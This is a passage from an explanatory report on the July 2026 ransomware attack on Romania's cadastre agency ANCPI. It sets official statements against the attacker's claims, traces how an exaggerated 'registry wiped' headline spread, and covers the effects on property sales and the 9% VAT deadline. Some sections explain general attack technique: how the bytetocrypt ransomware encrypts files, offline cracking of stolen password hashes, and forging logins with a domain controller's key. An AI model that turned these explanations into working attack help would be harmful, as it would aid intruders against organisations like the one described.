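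What the public was told is not easy to check, because ANCPI did not always date its notices. As late as 11 August, Cristea (2026) complained of an undated notice on the agency's homepage in *ANCPI dă noi detalii despre stadiul repunerii în funcțiune a platformei e-Terra*.

In the Wednesday statement, ANCPI also said that the data in its systems was safe and that the incident had not compromised it. Its staff had found the damage one day earlier, and DNSC finished its interim analysis a week later. ANCPI could have seen fairly quickly that the central database was still there, since it ran on separate machines, but it could hardly have known by Wednesday whether the intruder had copied anything. "Not compromised" means both that the data was intact and that nobody had copied it, so the early statement deserves less weight than the later ones, even where they agree.

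ANCPI's first forecast for the restart was wrong. In the Facebook post, it estimated that e-Terra would most likely be unavailable until the end of that week. *The cyberattack on ANCPI*, by Ispas, Ionescu and Bănică of the law firm Filip & Company, says ANCPI announced that e-Terra would be back on Sunday, 19 July. If this refers to the Facebook post, ANCPI's wording was a little more cautious, but notaries with sales waiting presumably read it the same way.

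Over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, ANCPI posted a longer notice on its homepage. Curierul Național's *ANCPI* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which the agency says it is responding to information circulating in public. ANCPI said it was reinstalling and strengthening its computer systems and would restore services in stages, after checking each component. Help Net Security reports that, according to the notice, the attacker had failed to wipe all of ANCPI's backups because the agency kept them in several locations. This implied that the attacker had wiped some of them. The agency also mentioned a criminal investigation, which DCNews included in the headline of *ANCPI, noi precizări privind atacul cibernetic* (2026).

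On Monday 20 July ANCPI said that the attack had not compromised its technical and legal databases, meaning the cadastre and the land books. This statement, the most important one for the later argument, was more specific than the assurance of the 15th because ANCPI named the records people were worried about.

ANCPI also said in another Facebook post that it was moving its applications to the government cloud, the state's shared computing service, and expected to finish by Wednesday 22 July (Pricop, 2026, *Aplicațiile Agenției pentru Cadastru, picate de șase zile*). DailyBusiness.ro's *Platformele ANCPI rămân indisponibile după atacul cibernetic* (2026) also gives this date for the move, but notes that the agency had no date for restoring services to users. According to bne IntelliNews, ANCPI planned to have authorised institutions check the applications and data after the move and write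 a report, and only then to estimate when services would resume.

Blaga, the agency's director, gave the same assurance that evening. A reporter asked when the applications would work again. Blaga did not answer, and Ionescu put that in the headline. Darău, the acting digital minister, said the fix was still in progress.

Cîmpean, DNSC's director, was more forthcoming in an interview with G4Media within a week of ANCPI's first assurance. He said investigators had so far found no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data or land registry certificates, but that the attackers had allegedly taken a limited amount of information, including user credentials and application source code. His account is consistent with ANCPI's assurance only if ANCPI meant the property records alone.

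### The attacker's version

ByteToBreach's claims come from someone who was trying to sell the stolen data and therefore had reason to exaggerate its value.

On 15 July, ByteToBreach posted on a hacking forum, offering data on Romanian citizens from several databases, a copy of the GitLab servers with the source code of e-Terra and of RENNS (the national register of street names and addresses), and "a version of my little ransomware program". The post included screenshots from inside the network. Help Net Security called the claim unverified but said it might well be true, noting that earlier victims had confirmed some of ByteToBreach's leaks.

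Cîmpean acknowledged that source code had been stolen, as the offer claimed, and DNSC's analysis later traced the intruder to the GitLab server. The offer's claim about citizens' data went further than anything Cîmpean would confirm.

ByteToBreach also mocked the official notice about "technical problems" as an understatement, so the post came after ANCPI's first announcement. The post then said, "An offer of assistance was made, but without insistence or pressure." ByteToBreach had used similar language before, on the website that displayed victims as if they were customers. The "assistance" was probably an offer to unlock the files or explain the break-in for a fee, which most people would call extortion. But the sentence includes no sum, deadline or threat to delete anything.

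The hacker also claimed "to have begun backup copies of stolen data" to stop anyone restoring it, according to the technology site Cybernews, as quoted in Slashdot's *Hacker Wipes Romania's Entire Land Registry Database*. The word missing after "begun" is almost certainly "deleting". The security newsletter Risky Business gave a stronger version of the claim, in which the hacker had already deleted the backups. ANCPI's weekend notice is compatible with either version, as long as some copies survived.

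On 17 July Euronews Romania published an interview, conducted over the messaging app Signal, with a person who claimed to be the hacker. Marin (2026) reported it the same evening in *Hackerul care susține că a spart serverele Agenției pentru Cadastru*. The person apologised to Romanians and to the country's IT professionals for the intrusion. Asked whether citizens should worry about the stolen data, the person answered, "I don't sell this data to just anyone," which implied that the data was for sale. The Record could not verify who the person was.

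ThreatCluster's *Hacker Claims Responsibility for ANCPI Attack, Assures Data Not for Sale*, a short digest of the Euronews article, reports that in the interview the hacker denied rumours of a €10 million ransom and added that such discussions were only for the relevant parties. This leaves open whether ByteToBreach had asked for money. The digest's headline misstates the hacker's answer about whether the data was for sale.

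In the passages these outlets quote, ByteToBreach never claims to have erased the land registry. That is a little surprising, because a seller who boasted about ransomware and backups had good reason to boast about erasing a country's property records too.

### How "systems and backups" became the whole registry

The earliest known version of the headline dates from Monday 20 July. Cimpanu (2026) wrote in *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database*, the lead story of that day's Risky Business newsletter, that a hacker had breached ANCPI and wiped the entire database after a failed extortion attempt.

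The headline claimed more than Cimpanu's unnamed sources had said. They said the hacker had entered with valid credentials, mapped the internal systems, and "wiped systems and backups" after failing to extort the agency. Those systems could easily have been the virtual machines that ran ANCPI's applications. Cimpanu may have had other grounds for writing that the database itself was gone, but the article gives none.

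The newsletter also omitted ANCPI's statement, by then five days old, that its data was safe. It did mention the notice about rebuilding the network, and said the agency "appears to have had an offline copy". ANCPI had spoken of backups in several locations, and the offline copy seems to have been Cimpanu's inference. As a result, readers were told that Romania had lost its registry and was restoring it from a backup, while the agency maintained that it had not lost the registry.

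Later articles also copied the detail that officials had restored ANCPI's website. Three weeks afterwards, Cristea found the site still down, apart from the notice on its homepage. Probably only that page had come back by 20 July.

Cybernews covered the story at about the same time, and Slashdot, a discussion site for technology news, shared its report with a large audience on 20 July. The Cybernews report included quotations from the forum post that were not in the Risky Business newsletter. The rest closely matches the newsletter, including the valid credentials, the offline copy and the network rebuilt "from scratch", so Cybernews probably worked from it.

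Cybernews changed one detail, writing that the hacker "deleted all data they had stolen", including internal documents, employee credentials and land registry data. This is confusing, because deleting a stolen copy would not harm the owner, and ByteToBreach was trying to sell that copy. Cybernews presumably meant that the hacker had copied the data and then deleted the originals. The headline about the registry's deletion was already out by then, so the "stolen data" wording looks like an attempt to explain that claim rather than the source of it.

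Slashdot's summary was more cautious than its headline, saying the hacker had "reportedly" wiped the database. Some of the site's readers also had doubts. One titled a comment "I'm Romanian and this is BS", and moderators gave it the highest score, five. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a reader who had worried that people would be unable to prove what they owned was reassured by the offline copy. The reader recalled a town that had lost its land records in a 1982 flood and rebuilt them from people's own papers and neighbours' testimony. Much of the long discussion that followed was about how a country might do the same.

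The extortion attempt was no better established than the erasure. On the same day, Risky Business published a podcast version of its bulletin, also prepared by Cimpanu. In the transcript in StationLM's *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* (2026), the presenter says that the hacker "did not try to extort the agency", which contradicts the newsletter. The transcript is automatic and garbles several names, but software seems unlikely to have misheard "failed to extort" that way. Perhaps Cimpanu's sources disagreed, or perhaps somebody took ByteToBreach's phrase "without insistence or pressure" at face value. StationLM's summary of the episode also wrongly lists the valid credentials under insider threats, as if an employee had been involved.

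By 21 July the story had reached several other languages, usually without the sourcing:

- The French site Developpez made the erasure the hacker's own boast, in *Un pirate revendique l'effacement de l'intégralité de la base de données*, although the quoted parts of the forum post contain no such boast.
- In Spanish, Alvy (2026), in *Rumanía se quedó sin registro de la propiedad*, had the attacker threaten to delete the registry unless paid, and had the Romanians refuse because they do not negotiate with criminals.
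- The German site it-daily dropped the country from its English headline, which became *Hacker Wipes Entire European Government Database*.
- The Greek radio station Focus FM reported the deletion of the whole digital database as a fact, and the Greek technology site iGuRu was still doing so on 26 July.

The threat and the refusal in the Spanish version are examples of how the story grew. Neither is in the Risky Business newsletter, but a reader would expect both if a hacker really had wiped a registry after failing to get paid.

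On 21 July bne IntelliNews reported ANCPI's denial, which most other outlets had left out, but wrote that "KELA and other researchers" had challenged it by reporting the deletion of the database. This made the claim sound much better supported than it had in the Risky Business newsletter, which had attributed it to unnamed sources. Risky Business had cited KELA only on who ByteToBreach might be, and bne IntelliNews may have confused the two attributions.

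A day later IANS, an American firm that advises companies on security, published *A Hacker Stole Romania's Entire Land Registry Database* (2026). The article describes the credentials, previously called "valid", as stolen, and turns Cîmpean's remark about recent warnings into an instruction from DNSC to ANCPI itself. It also gives several experts' views on what other organisations should learn. One of them, Jake Williams, calls the attack a case of destructive action "after negotiations failed".

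IANS's account is very hard to fit to the official timeline. It says that ByteToBreach posted on the forum, then deleted everything days later because ANCPI had failed to comply. But ANCPI's staff found the damage on the morning of 14 July, before the forum post and before ANCPI had announced anything. A demand would have had to arrive and fail before the agency knew it had an intruder. ByteToBreach could have written over the weekend to an address that nobody was reading, but that would not be a failed negotiation. More likely, the encryption and deletion came first and any demand for money came with them or afterwards, as is usual with ransomware.

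Some English-language coverage left out the claim. The Record opened its article with ANCPI's statement that the core databases were intact. Help Net Security, which updated its article on the morning of 20 July, reported only an outage and an unverified offer of data. Both relied mainly on what ANCPI had published.

### The government's release of 27 July

Sources also differ by one day on the date of the government's statement. Romania Insider's *Romania confirms ransomware attack on cadastre agency, no timeline for full recovery* (2026) gives 28 July, the day of its own article. Bursa, also writing on the 28th, says the government issued the release "yesterday", and Agerpres carried a government release, presumably the same one, on the 27th (*Comunicat de presă*, 2026). The 27th is therefore more likely to be correct.

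The government confirmed in the release that the attack used ransomware. It said the attackers had encrypted and deleted part of the virtualisation infrastructure, the virtual machines that ran ANCPI's applications, but had not affected the central database of properties and property rights. It gave no timetable for a full recovery.

This was better evidence than ANCPI's statements in the first week, because DNSC had since completed its interim analysis. It also showed how both sides could have been partly right. Someone who knew about the attack could truthfully have told a journalist that the hacker had wiped systems, while ANCPI truthfully said that the property records were still there. The 20 July headline would have been much easier to correct if ANCPI had said on 15 July which machines it had lost.

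Romania Insider noted an apparent gap in the government's account, which did not explain what leverage the attackers had over ANCPI if the core data was safe. The outage gave them some, and ByteToBreach also had source code and credentials to sell. Bursa accused the government of turning a major institutional failure into a reassuring story about reconstruction and "necessary lessons", and argued that DNSC's own report contradicted that story.

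The release had less effect abroad than the headline. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, soberly summarised the incident as a reported breach that had temporarily disrupted property sales. But its summary, published on 3 August, said websites and apps had been down for a week, the figure in the articles of 20 July, although e-Terra had been down for almost three weeks by 3 August. Rescana, which cites the Risky Business story, corrected its account of the break-in, but the Risky Business newsletter still carried its original headline on 30 August, with no correction.

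## What was deleted, encrypted and stolen

By DNSC's count, the intruder deleted about 100 of ANCPI's 1,083 virtual machines, or roughly 9%. This figure excludes encrypted machines. Hulea reports that the encryption program ran on several hypervisors, but neither Hulea nor the other summaries of DNSC's analysis give the number of virtual machines it damaged.

The attack took down e-Terra, the payments site, the online maps, the Agricultural Register and the address register, RENNS. It also took down MyEterra, a companion site for property owners, and the systems for the Owners' Register and for property titles. Rescana reports that the agency's email also stopped working.

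### Why losing 9% stopped nearly everything

An installation of a thousand virtual machines normally includes test systems, old versions and spares that few users would miss. The essential machines depend on one another, so if e-Terra's web server, application server or identity component is missing, notaries cannot view any records.

If the intruder deleted 100 of the 1,083 machines at random, an application that needs ten machines would have roughly a 38% chance of keeping all of them, or (1 − 100/1,083)^10. For an application that needs twenty, the chance would be about 14%. The intruder could also have chosen specific machines, because vCenter lists every machine by name. Encryption added to the damage, since the storage attached to one hypervisor can hold the disks of dozens of machines.

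ANCPI also kept systems switched off on purpose. On 20 July it said that affected systems had to stay isolated until it had dealt with every weakness it found, according to The Record. This was sensible because a server that still worked might have contained a hidden way back in. Bursa reports that the intruder had reached most of the agency's physical and virtual equipment, including network devices. The length of the outage is therefore a poor measure of how much the intruder destroyed.

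The web address of Novacovici's article of 9 September gives a much higher figure of 1,000 deleted virtual servers, but the headline does not. A web address often preserves an article's first headline, so the editors may have dropped the number later. The figure may come from confusion with the total of 1,083, or officials may have included encrypted machines when they spoke to parliament that month. Bursa, Hulea and Rescana all give about 100, but they are not independent sources because they all took the figure from DNSC's interim analysis. Both figures are counts of computers and do not show how many property records survived.

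### How bytetocrypt locks files

TLPBLACK, a security company that investigates break-ins, analyzed bytetocrypt, the encryption program the intruder ran on the hypervisors. Khushal reposted the company's summary on the security forum MalwareTips under the title *Technical analysis of ByteToCrypt, the custom Linux ransomware*.

Like most ransomware, bytetocrypt uses two kinds of encryption. It generates a new key for each file and encrypts the contents with AES, a fast standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key, using a slower method called RSA. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, and the private key never has to leave the attacker's computer. The program can therefore run on a victim's server without containing anything that would undo the damage.

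The public key contains a number *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, and an exponent *e*. Leaving aside some safeguards, RSA turns a file's key *k* into *c* = *k*^*e* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *k*^*e* by *n*. The attacker recovers the key as *k* = *c*^*d* mod *n*. The exponent *d* is easy to calculate from the two primes, but nobody has published a practical way to find the primes from *n* alone at the key lengths normally used. Guessing the file's key directly is also impractical, because even the shortest AES key has 2^128 possible values (about 3.4 × 10^38), and a correct guess would open only one file.

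TLPBLACK found the program fragile and full of errors, but could not find a way to break its encryption. It concluded that a capable software developer with little experience of ransomware had written it. This fits what is known of ByteToBreach, which was not known to have used ransomware before July.

The program encrypts whatever directory the operator runs it on. It was not designed for VMware, and it damages virtual machines only because a hypervisor stores their disks as ordinary large files. In other cases in 2026, TLPBLACK saw attackers use the same method, first gaining full control of a server and then running a general-purpose encryption program from its storage. Ransomware written for VMware usually shuts the virtual machines down first, because a running machine keeps its disk file locked. With bytetocrypt, the operator would have to shut them down separately or accept that some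 files might not be encrypted. The operator also can't control the program once it has started. It encrypts the files and carries out the ransom tasks, then tries to remove its own traces.

TLPBLACK lists several defects. Their likely effects on a victim are mixed:

| Defect in bytetocrypt | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Treats a reading error as the end of the file | Encrypts only part of the file; the rest may be lost |
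| Cuts long file paths to a fixed length | Fails to find some files, which stay readable |
| Ignores failed deletions and renames | May leave a readable original behind |
| Loses metadata | A recovered file may lack its dates, owner or permissions |
| Can announce success after partial failure | The attacker may not know which files are beyond repair |

Some of these errors help the victim, but others would make paying a ransom less worthwhile. If the program lost part of a virtual machine's disk, even the attacker's private key could not restore that part.

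One defect could in principle make a key predictable, because the program ignores failures in generating random numbers. TLPBLACK's conclusion that the bugs do not reveal the keys applies only to correctly generated keys. Its summary does not mention any file recovered by guessing a key.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that TLPBLACK studied the same version that ran at ANCPI. Rescana noted in September that nobody had published a comprehensive set of technical fingerprints from the attack.

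### Why there is no decryptor

DNSC had no decryptor (a tool that unlocks files without the attacker's help) and found none in public sources, according to Hulea. Free decryptors usually appear after researchers find a mistake in the encryption, police seize the keys, or the attackers release them. TLPBLACK found no usable mistake, and ByteToBreach presumably still holds the private key.

TLPBLACK names a few other ways to recover files. Investigators can sometimes capture a file's key from memory while the encrypting program is running, or save a readable copy that another program still has open. Both chances disappear quickly, and ANCPI's staff didn't find the damage until Tuesday morning. Specialists can also search the storage for data that hasn't been overwritten. If these methods fail, the victim needs a backup the intruder couldn't reach.

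A decryptor could not have restored the hundred or so deleted machines, because there were no encrypted files left to unlock. Pomaranski (2026), in *How stolen credentials and known vulnerabilities brought Romania's land registry*, points out that deletion can also hurt an extortionist, who loses something the victim might have paid to get back. Pomaranski works for the security company ThreatLocker and wrote without DNSC's technical findings. The article therefore treats the use of ransomware as only the attacker's claim, and suggests that ordinary administrators' tools could have done all the damage.

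Cîmpean, DNSC's director, had encouraged this view. He told G4Media that ByteToBreach offers to help victims clean up the chaos for a fee, and that ransomware groups do not work like this. But DNSC's own analysis, dated 22 July, classed the attack as double-extortion ransomware. The label fits, since the attack involved both encryption and theft. Cîmpean may still be right about how ByteToBreach hoped to get paid. It is unclear why the intruder also deleted so many machines. The aim may have been to make recovery harder, or the intruder may simply have been inexperienced.

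### Source code and two million user records

DNSC confirmed that the intruder stole source code and that ByteToBreach published fragments of it. ByteToBreach also claims to have the whole GitLab server, which is quite plausible because an intruder who controls a code server can usually copy everything on it.

A buyer can search the source code for weaknesses and use them against the live system, although the code itself contains no land books. Bursa raised this concern when the government announced that e-Terra would restart on its existing version and be updated afterwards, asking which flaws would stay open in the meantime.

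According to Bursa, DNSC found that the intruder had extracted an estimated two million records from the directory of ePay users. The records contained names, email addresses, identifiers and password hashes. DNSC recognised the users as members of the public, not ANCPI staff, because many of the addresses were personal Gmail and Yahoo accounts. Two million is about one record for every ten people in Romania, though some people probably had more than one account.

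A hash hides the password, but a thief can test guesses against it by running each one through the same scrambling function and checking whether the result matches. This happens on the thief's own computer, so ANCPI can't block it after five wrong attempts. How long it takes depends on the function and on whether each password had its own random addition, called a salt. Without salts, the thief can check one guess against all two million hashes at once. Bursa complained that the government had not said how ANCPI stored the passwords.

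DNSC's written analysis superseded Cîmpean's statement that investigators had found no evidence of stolen personal data, since names and email addresses are personal data under European law. On 27 July the government advised ePay users to change their passwords, especially if they used the same one elsewhere, but did not tell them their records had been stolen. Bursa called the advice an indirect admission and asked whether ANCPI would inform users individually and whether it had notified the data protection authority in time.

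The criticism is fair. A general recommendation is easy to ignore, and anyone who used the same password for ePay and email needed to know about the theft.

The two million figure is somewhat less certain than the theft itself. Actualitatea Prahoveană repeats it, and Rescana gives about two million hashes. But Rescana also describes the confirmed theft as "credential samples", and Hulea omits the user records from the list of confirmed losses. The most likely explanation is that DNSC found signs of a very large extraction, while ByteToBreach published only samples. No outside researcher has reported counting the full set.

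### The copy of the domain controller

The intruder also targeted DC1, one of ANCPI's domain controllers, the servers that check employees' passwords and decide which computers and files they may use. DC1 stores a hash of every account's password and a secret key that the network uses to verify users who have already logged in. A thief with a full copy can take as long as they need to try to crack the hashes. They can also use the key to forge proof of identity for any account, including an administrator's, until the agency changes it. ANCPI's antivirus contract covered 4,500 users, so DC1 probably held several thousand accounts.

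Accounts of DNSC's analysis differ on whether the copy succeeded. Hulea says the intruder copied DC1 to an outside server with scp, a standard program for sending files between computers. Bursa says a command DNSC found confirms the transfer. Rescana calls it an "attempted" copy of the machine's disk, although its timeline lists the transfer without that qualification.

All three could easily be describing the same piece of evidence. A recorded scp command proves that somebody started a transfer, but not that it finished. To confirm that it did, investigators would need a record of how much data left the network, or the stolen copy itself. The firewall's seven-minute logs would have been little help. The attackers probably had enough time, since a 60-gigabyte disk, an ordinary size, takes about 80 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second.

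The files that ByteToBreach published also do not show whether anyone copied a domain controller's disk. They include the map of ANCPI's accounts and permissions that KELA examined, but an intruder can usually build such a map by querying a domain controller from an ordinary account. Pomaranski adds that the files contained employees' personal data and at least one encoded password.

The transfer very probably began and may well have finished. Whether it finished should have made little practical difference to ANCPI, because it could safely reopen its network only by assuming that the thief had every password hash on the server. DC1 may not have been the only machine copied. Bursa says that DNSC's report mentions the theft of "some virtual machines".

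### Did the attacker erase the entire registry?

The intruder almost certainly did not erase the registry. Its central database was on a separate Exadata system, not on the virtual machines that the intruder could delete through vCenter. The intruder would have had to break into that system as well to erase it, and investigators found no sign of this.

DNSC's published reasoning is mainly about theft. According to Hulea, DNSC thought the attacker was unlikely to have data from Exadata because the screenshots ByteToBreach had published showed no access to it. Bursa similarly reports that the available evidence does not demonstrate access. Rescana lists Exadata as "not accessed", which is a slightly stronger claim than the other two make.

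Screenshots are limited evidence, since a seller chooses what to show. But ByteToBreach had a strong incentive to show its most valuable data, and had released passport data after the attack on Uzbekistan's airline to prove that the break-in was real. A few well-known politicians' land books would have served as similar proof here. None appeared, which is a fairly good reason to doubt that ByteToBreach had them.

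Some doubt remains because the intruder controlled the application server, which had a working connection to the database, and could have read some property records without DNSC finding a trace, particularly given ANCPI's poor logging. Erasing nearly eleven million records would have been much harder to miss.

In its release of 27 July, the government went further than DNSC and said that the integrity of the cadastral and land book records was confirmed. Confirming integrity requires comparing the records with a trustworthy copy or checking the database's history of changes. Bursa's account of the release does not describe either check. ANCPI later told Păvălașc in writing that technical checks had found no sign of compromise, but gave no other details about them.

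### The attacker's claim and the question of leverage

A person who claimed to be the hacker gave a different account in the interview of 17 July. According to TLPBLACK's summary, this person said the attackers had copied the main databases instead of encrypting them. TLPBLACK warns against relying on such statements. It is also unclear which databases the person meant, because the directory of ePay users could count as one.

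If the attacker's claim were true, Romania would have suffered a very serious data breach. But the claim still wouldn't support the headline that spread abroad, because copying a database and leaving it unencrypted doesn't erase it.

Cimpanu, citing unnamed sources, reported that the attacker wiped "systems and backups". Pomaranski interprets this as production systems and the backups the attacker could reach, and advises treating the report as journalism, not forensic evidence. Read this way, the report was largely right, because DNSC also found that systems and backup files had been deleted.

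Romania Insider asked what leverage the attackers had if the core data was safe. DNSC's findings also provide most of the answer. The attackers held the only known key to the encrypted machines, and the person in the interview said that help with decryption was negotiable for payment. They also had two million user records to sell or publish. A ransomware attack can be profitable without touching the victim's most important database if the victim can't work without its other computers.

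Erasing the database would have left the attackers with less to bargain with, unless they had kept a copy. So it is reasonable to ask the government about the attackers' leverage, but the question is not evidence that the land registry was gone.

### What the restored service can prove

ANCPI restarted e-Terra on 11 August, so Romania had not permanently lost its land registry. The restart does not prove that the database was never deleted, because technicians could have restored erased records from a backup, and the result might look much the same to a notary.

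The difference would probably show in the newest entries. A backup is usually at least a few hours old, so a restored database would tend to lack the last registrations before the attack. Notaries and owners with business at the registry in the week of 10 July would probably notice, because each application has its own date and number. Rescana's account, which runs to mid-September, mentions no missing entries and says, based on official statements, that the land books kept their integrity.

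Independent researchers have examined only the encryption program, which TLPBLACK studied, and the published files, which KELA studied. The count of deleted machines, the estimate of two million user records and the reported condition of the central database all come from Romanian state bodies. DNSC deserves more trust than ANCPI on these points because it had not run the systems and it criticised ANCPI harshly. But no outside auditor has reported inspecting the Exadata machines. Anyone who holds an old land book extract can compare it with a new one. Each comparison would cover only one property, but many of them would be a useful check.

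The official assurances concern only the central database. According to Rescana, several other services were still unavailable to the public on 13 September, including the system for property titles and the Register of Transcriptions and Inscriptions, an older record of property deeds. The intruder may have deleted only the programs that display these records, or some of the records too. The statements about Exadata do not settle this, and it could matter a good deal to an owner whose title exists mainly in the older records.

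## The halt in property sales

With e-Terra down from 14 July, ANCPI could not issue land book extracts, so notaries across Romania could not authenticate sales or new mortgages. Banks could not register mortgages either. Because banks usually pay out a home loan only once the mortgage is registered, some sellers who had already signed had to wait for their money.

A new block of flats is a single property until ANCPI approves its division and opens a land book for each flat. Surveyors file the division plans through e-Terra, so developers with finished buildings could not prepare the flats for sale. Creditors could not register seizures of debtors' property, and court cases that needed an up-to-date land book presumably stalled.

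### How many sales were lost or delayed

ANCPI counted 381,094 properties sold in the first nine months of 2026, 17.8% fewer than a year earlier, according to Meilă (2026), in *Analiză*. Most of the fall came in the third quarter, when sales dropped by 66,000 according to ACTMedia's *Over 108,000 properties sold in July-September, fewer than in 2025* (2026), or almost 38% according to Capital's *Piața imobiliară din România, scădere puternică a vânzărilor*.

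| Properties sold | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | about 290,000 | about 273,000 | −6% |
| July to September | about 174,000 | about 108,000 | −38% |
| January to September | 463,592 | 381,094 | −17.8% |

A normal month in the first half of 2026 therefore had about 45,500 property sales, including land as well as homes. The quarterly total does not show how sales were spread over July, August and September.

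The market was already shrinking before the attack, so the outage did not cause the whole fall. If third-quarter sales had dropped by the same 6% as in the first half, they would have totalled about 164,000. The actual figure was 56,000 lower, a gap of about one month's sales. That fits a four-week outage with little catching up by the end of September.

This estimate is rough. ANCPI presumably counts a sale when one of its offices processes it, so some of the missing sales may have been signed in September but not yet processed. July 2025 may also have been unusually busy because it was the last month before a tax increase. Giaca (2026) also warns in *Piața imobiliară pare în scădere cu 17,8%* that ANCPI's data only partly reflect demand.

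On 6 August a property broker estimated that the outage had postponed home sales worth more than €1 billion (Agerpres, *Tranzacții rezidențiale de peste un miliard de euro au fost amânate*, 2026). At a guessed €100,000 per home, that would be about 10,000 homes in a little over three weeks, which is plausible for a country with 45,500 property sales of all kinds a month. Many of the buyers who postponed will have come back. Popescu, an analyst quoted in Agerpres' *Cadastre blockage comes at a time of recovery of the residential market* (2026), was more worried about nervous buyers cancelling their purchases.

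The best available figures on lending predate the attack. PACT's *Propunere de modificare legislativă* (2026), a note by an employers' group for accountants and tax advisers, cites central bank data. In 2025 banks granted a record of about €10.9 billion in mortgage loans, of which about €5.1 billion was new lending for home purchases. New housing loans then fell to 8.3 billion lei in January and February 2026, from 9.4 billion lei a year earlier. If lending for purchases had continued at the 2025 rate and then stopped completely for four weeks, the outage would have delayed roughly €390 million in loans. This is only an estimate of the lending that could have been delayed, since some borrowers had completed the paperwork before 14 July.

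### Who could still pay 9% VAT

The attack came 17 days before a tax deadline. Law 141/2025 had ended the reduced 9% rate of value added tax on new homes. Its first stated aim, in the official text published by ANAF (2025), the national tax agency, was to correct Romania's excessive budget deficit. From August 2025 most buyers of new homes paid the standard rate of 21%. The law made an exception for people who had already committed themselves to a purchase. They could still buy one home at 9% if they met all these conditions:

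- The home had no more than 120 square metres of usable space and cost no more than 600,000 lei before tax, including the land.
- The buyer had signed a contract providing for an advance payment by 1 August 2025.
- If the contract dated from 3 to 31 July 2025, the buyer had paid at least 20% of the pre-tax price by the end of that month.
- The buyer had not bought another home at a reduced rate since 1 January 2023.
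- The home was fit to live in, and the seller delivered it by 31 July 2026.

The rise in VAT on new homes from 9% to 21% on 1 August applied only to people covered by the exception, and nobody new could qualify after the summer of 2025. Some English-language coverage made the deadline sound broader. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s real estate market still reeling from major cyberattack*, wrote that VAT on new homes would rise on that date.

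A home priced at 500,000 lei before tax costs 545,000 lei with 9% VAT and 605,000 lei with 21%, a difference of 60,000 lei (about $13,000). At the price limit of 600,000 lei, the difference is 72,000 lei. A buyer would usually have to pay the difference in cash, because the extra tax does not raise the bank's valuation of the home.

According to PACT, who bore the cost depended on the wording of the contract. If the contract gave a price plus VAT at the legal rate, the buyer owed the extra 60,000 lei. If it fixed a total of 545,000 lei including VAT, the seller would have had to pay the tax out of that sum, which at 21% would leave about 450,400 lei instead of 500,000. Other contracts were unclear about who should pay, and PACT expected some of these to end in court.

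### Buyers who were already running late

Some buyers would have missed the deadline even without the attack. PACT had been asking for an extension mainly because of how long it takes after a building is finished before a notary can handle the sale of its flats.

After the builders finish, a commission inspects and accepts the building. The town hall then certifies that it matches the building permit, and a surveyor measures the flats and draws up the plans. ANCPI's local office has 15 working days to approve the building and its division into flats. A notary authenticates the deed of division, and the local office then has another 15 working days to register it and open a land book for each flat. The notary can request an extract and authenticate the first sale only after these steps are complete.

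The two steps at ANCPI alone take 30 working days at the normal speed, and July 2026 had only 23. A developer whose building passed inspection on 30 June could therefore have met the deadline only by using the urgent procedure, which shortens each step to five working days. Even then, the other paperwork had to be ready and the registrar had to accept the file without asking for more documents. According to PACT, such requests can extend a single step to 30 to 45 calendar days, and offices differ in what they accept.

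The attack most clearly harmed buyers whose flats already had land books and who needed only an extract and a notary appointment. They were on course to pay 9% until the outage stopped them.

### From refusal to extension

The government's first reported response came on 20 July, when its head, Ilie Bolojan, told the leaders of his National Liberal Party that the reduced 9% VAT rate for homes would not be extended despite the outage, according to unnamed sources in DCNews' *Guvernul Bolojan nu prelungește cota redusă de TVA de 9% pentru locuințe* (2026). In a letter to the finance ministry, PACT put the theoretical cost of an extension to the state at between 6 and 7.2 million lei in revenue for every 100 sales. It could not give a total because there was no public national count of the buyers who qualified.

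In Parliament, however, the Social Democrats (PSD) proposed keeping the 9% VAT rate on homes until 1 October (Capital, *PSD și AUR intervin pentru cumpărătorii de locuințe*). The Senate approved an extension almost unanimously. The Chamber of Deputies, which had the final vote, passed it on 29 July by 287 votes to one, with two abstentions (Crăciun, 2026, *Parlamentul a decis prelungirea termenului pentru locuințele cu TVA de 9%*). President Nicușor Dan announced on 4 August that he had signed it (Teșcan, 2026, *Nicuşor Dan a promulgat legile pentru reducerea preţului carburanţilor şi prelungirea TVA*), and the official gazette published it as Law 161/2026 the same day. *Termenul pentru TVA de 9% la locuințe, prelungit oficial* (Crăciun, 2026) gives the law's terms.

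The law took effect on 7 August, moving the deadline to 30 September and leaving the other conditions unchanged. *Cine mai poate cumpăra o locuință cu TVA de 9%* (Antipa, 2026) explains that notaries had to check a register of reduced-rate purchases before authenticating a sale, and had to state the tax rate in the deed.

The old deadline had expired a week before the new law took effect, so parliament added a refund for the days in between. A qualifying buyer who signed between 1 and 6 August would pay 21% and, from 1 October, could ask the tax agency to refund the difference. Hardly anyone can have needed the refund, because ANCPI still could not issue extracts in the first week of August and those from before the attack had expired by late July. When the deputies voted on 29 July, they could not have known how long e-Terra would stay down.

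Two extra months were fairly generous for a four-week outage, but far less than PACT wanted. It had asked for a deadline of 31 July 2027, or at least 31 December 2026, because it was also trying to solve the older problem of slow paperwork.

The new deadline was tight for a block that still had to go through both steps at ANCPI. There were 37 working days from 11 August, when staff could use e-Terra again, to 30 September. At normal speed the two steps would take 30 working days, which would leave seven for the deed of division, the extract and the sale, assuming no backlog. On 17 August, Curierul Național's *Riscați să pierdeți achiziția unei locuințe cu cotă TVA redusă de 9%* (2026) still carried advice from a lawyer, Radu Pavel, for buyers who feared losing the lower rate.

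The extended 9% VAT rate on home purchases ended on 30 September, according to *S-a terminat perioada cu TVA de 9% la cumprărea unei locuințe* (2026). After that, a buyer whose flat was not ready faced the full difference in VAT, up to 72,000 lei.

### Missed deadlines in contracts

The tax extension did not cover deadlines in private contracts. In Romania, buyers and sellers often sign a preliminary contract with a deposit and a final date for the sale. If that date fell during the outage, they could not meet it.

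Under Article 1351 of the Civil Code, force majeure is an external event that nobody could foresee, overcome or avoid. Someone who breaks a contract because of it does not owe damages. The argument for applying it here is strong because the parties could not complete a sale without an extract and had no influence over ANCPI's servers. PACT also called the outage external and unforeseeable.

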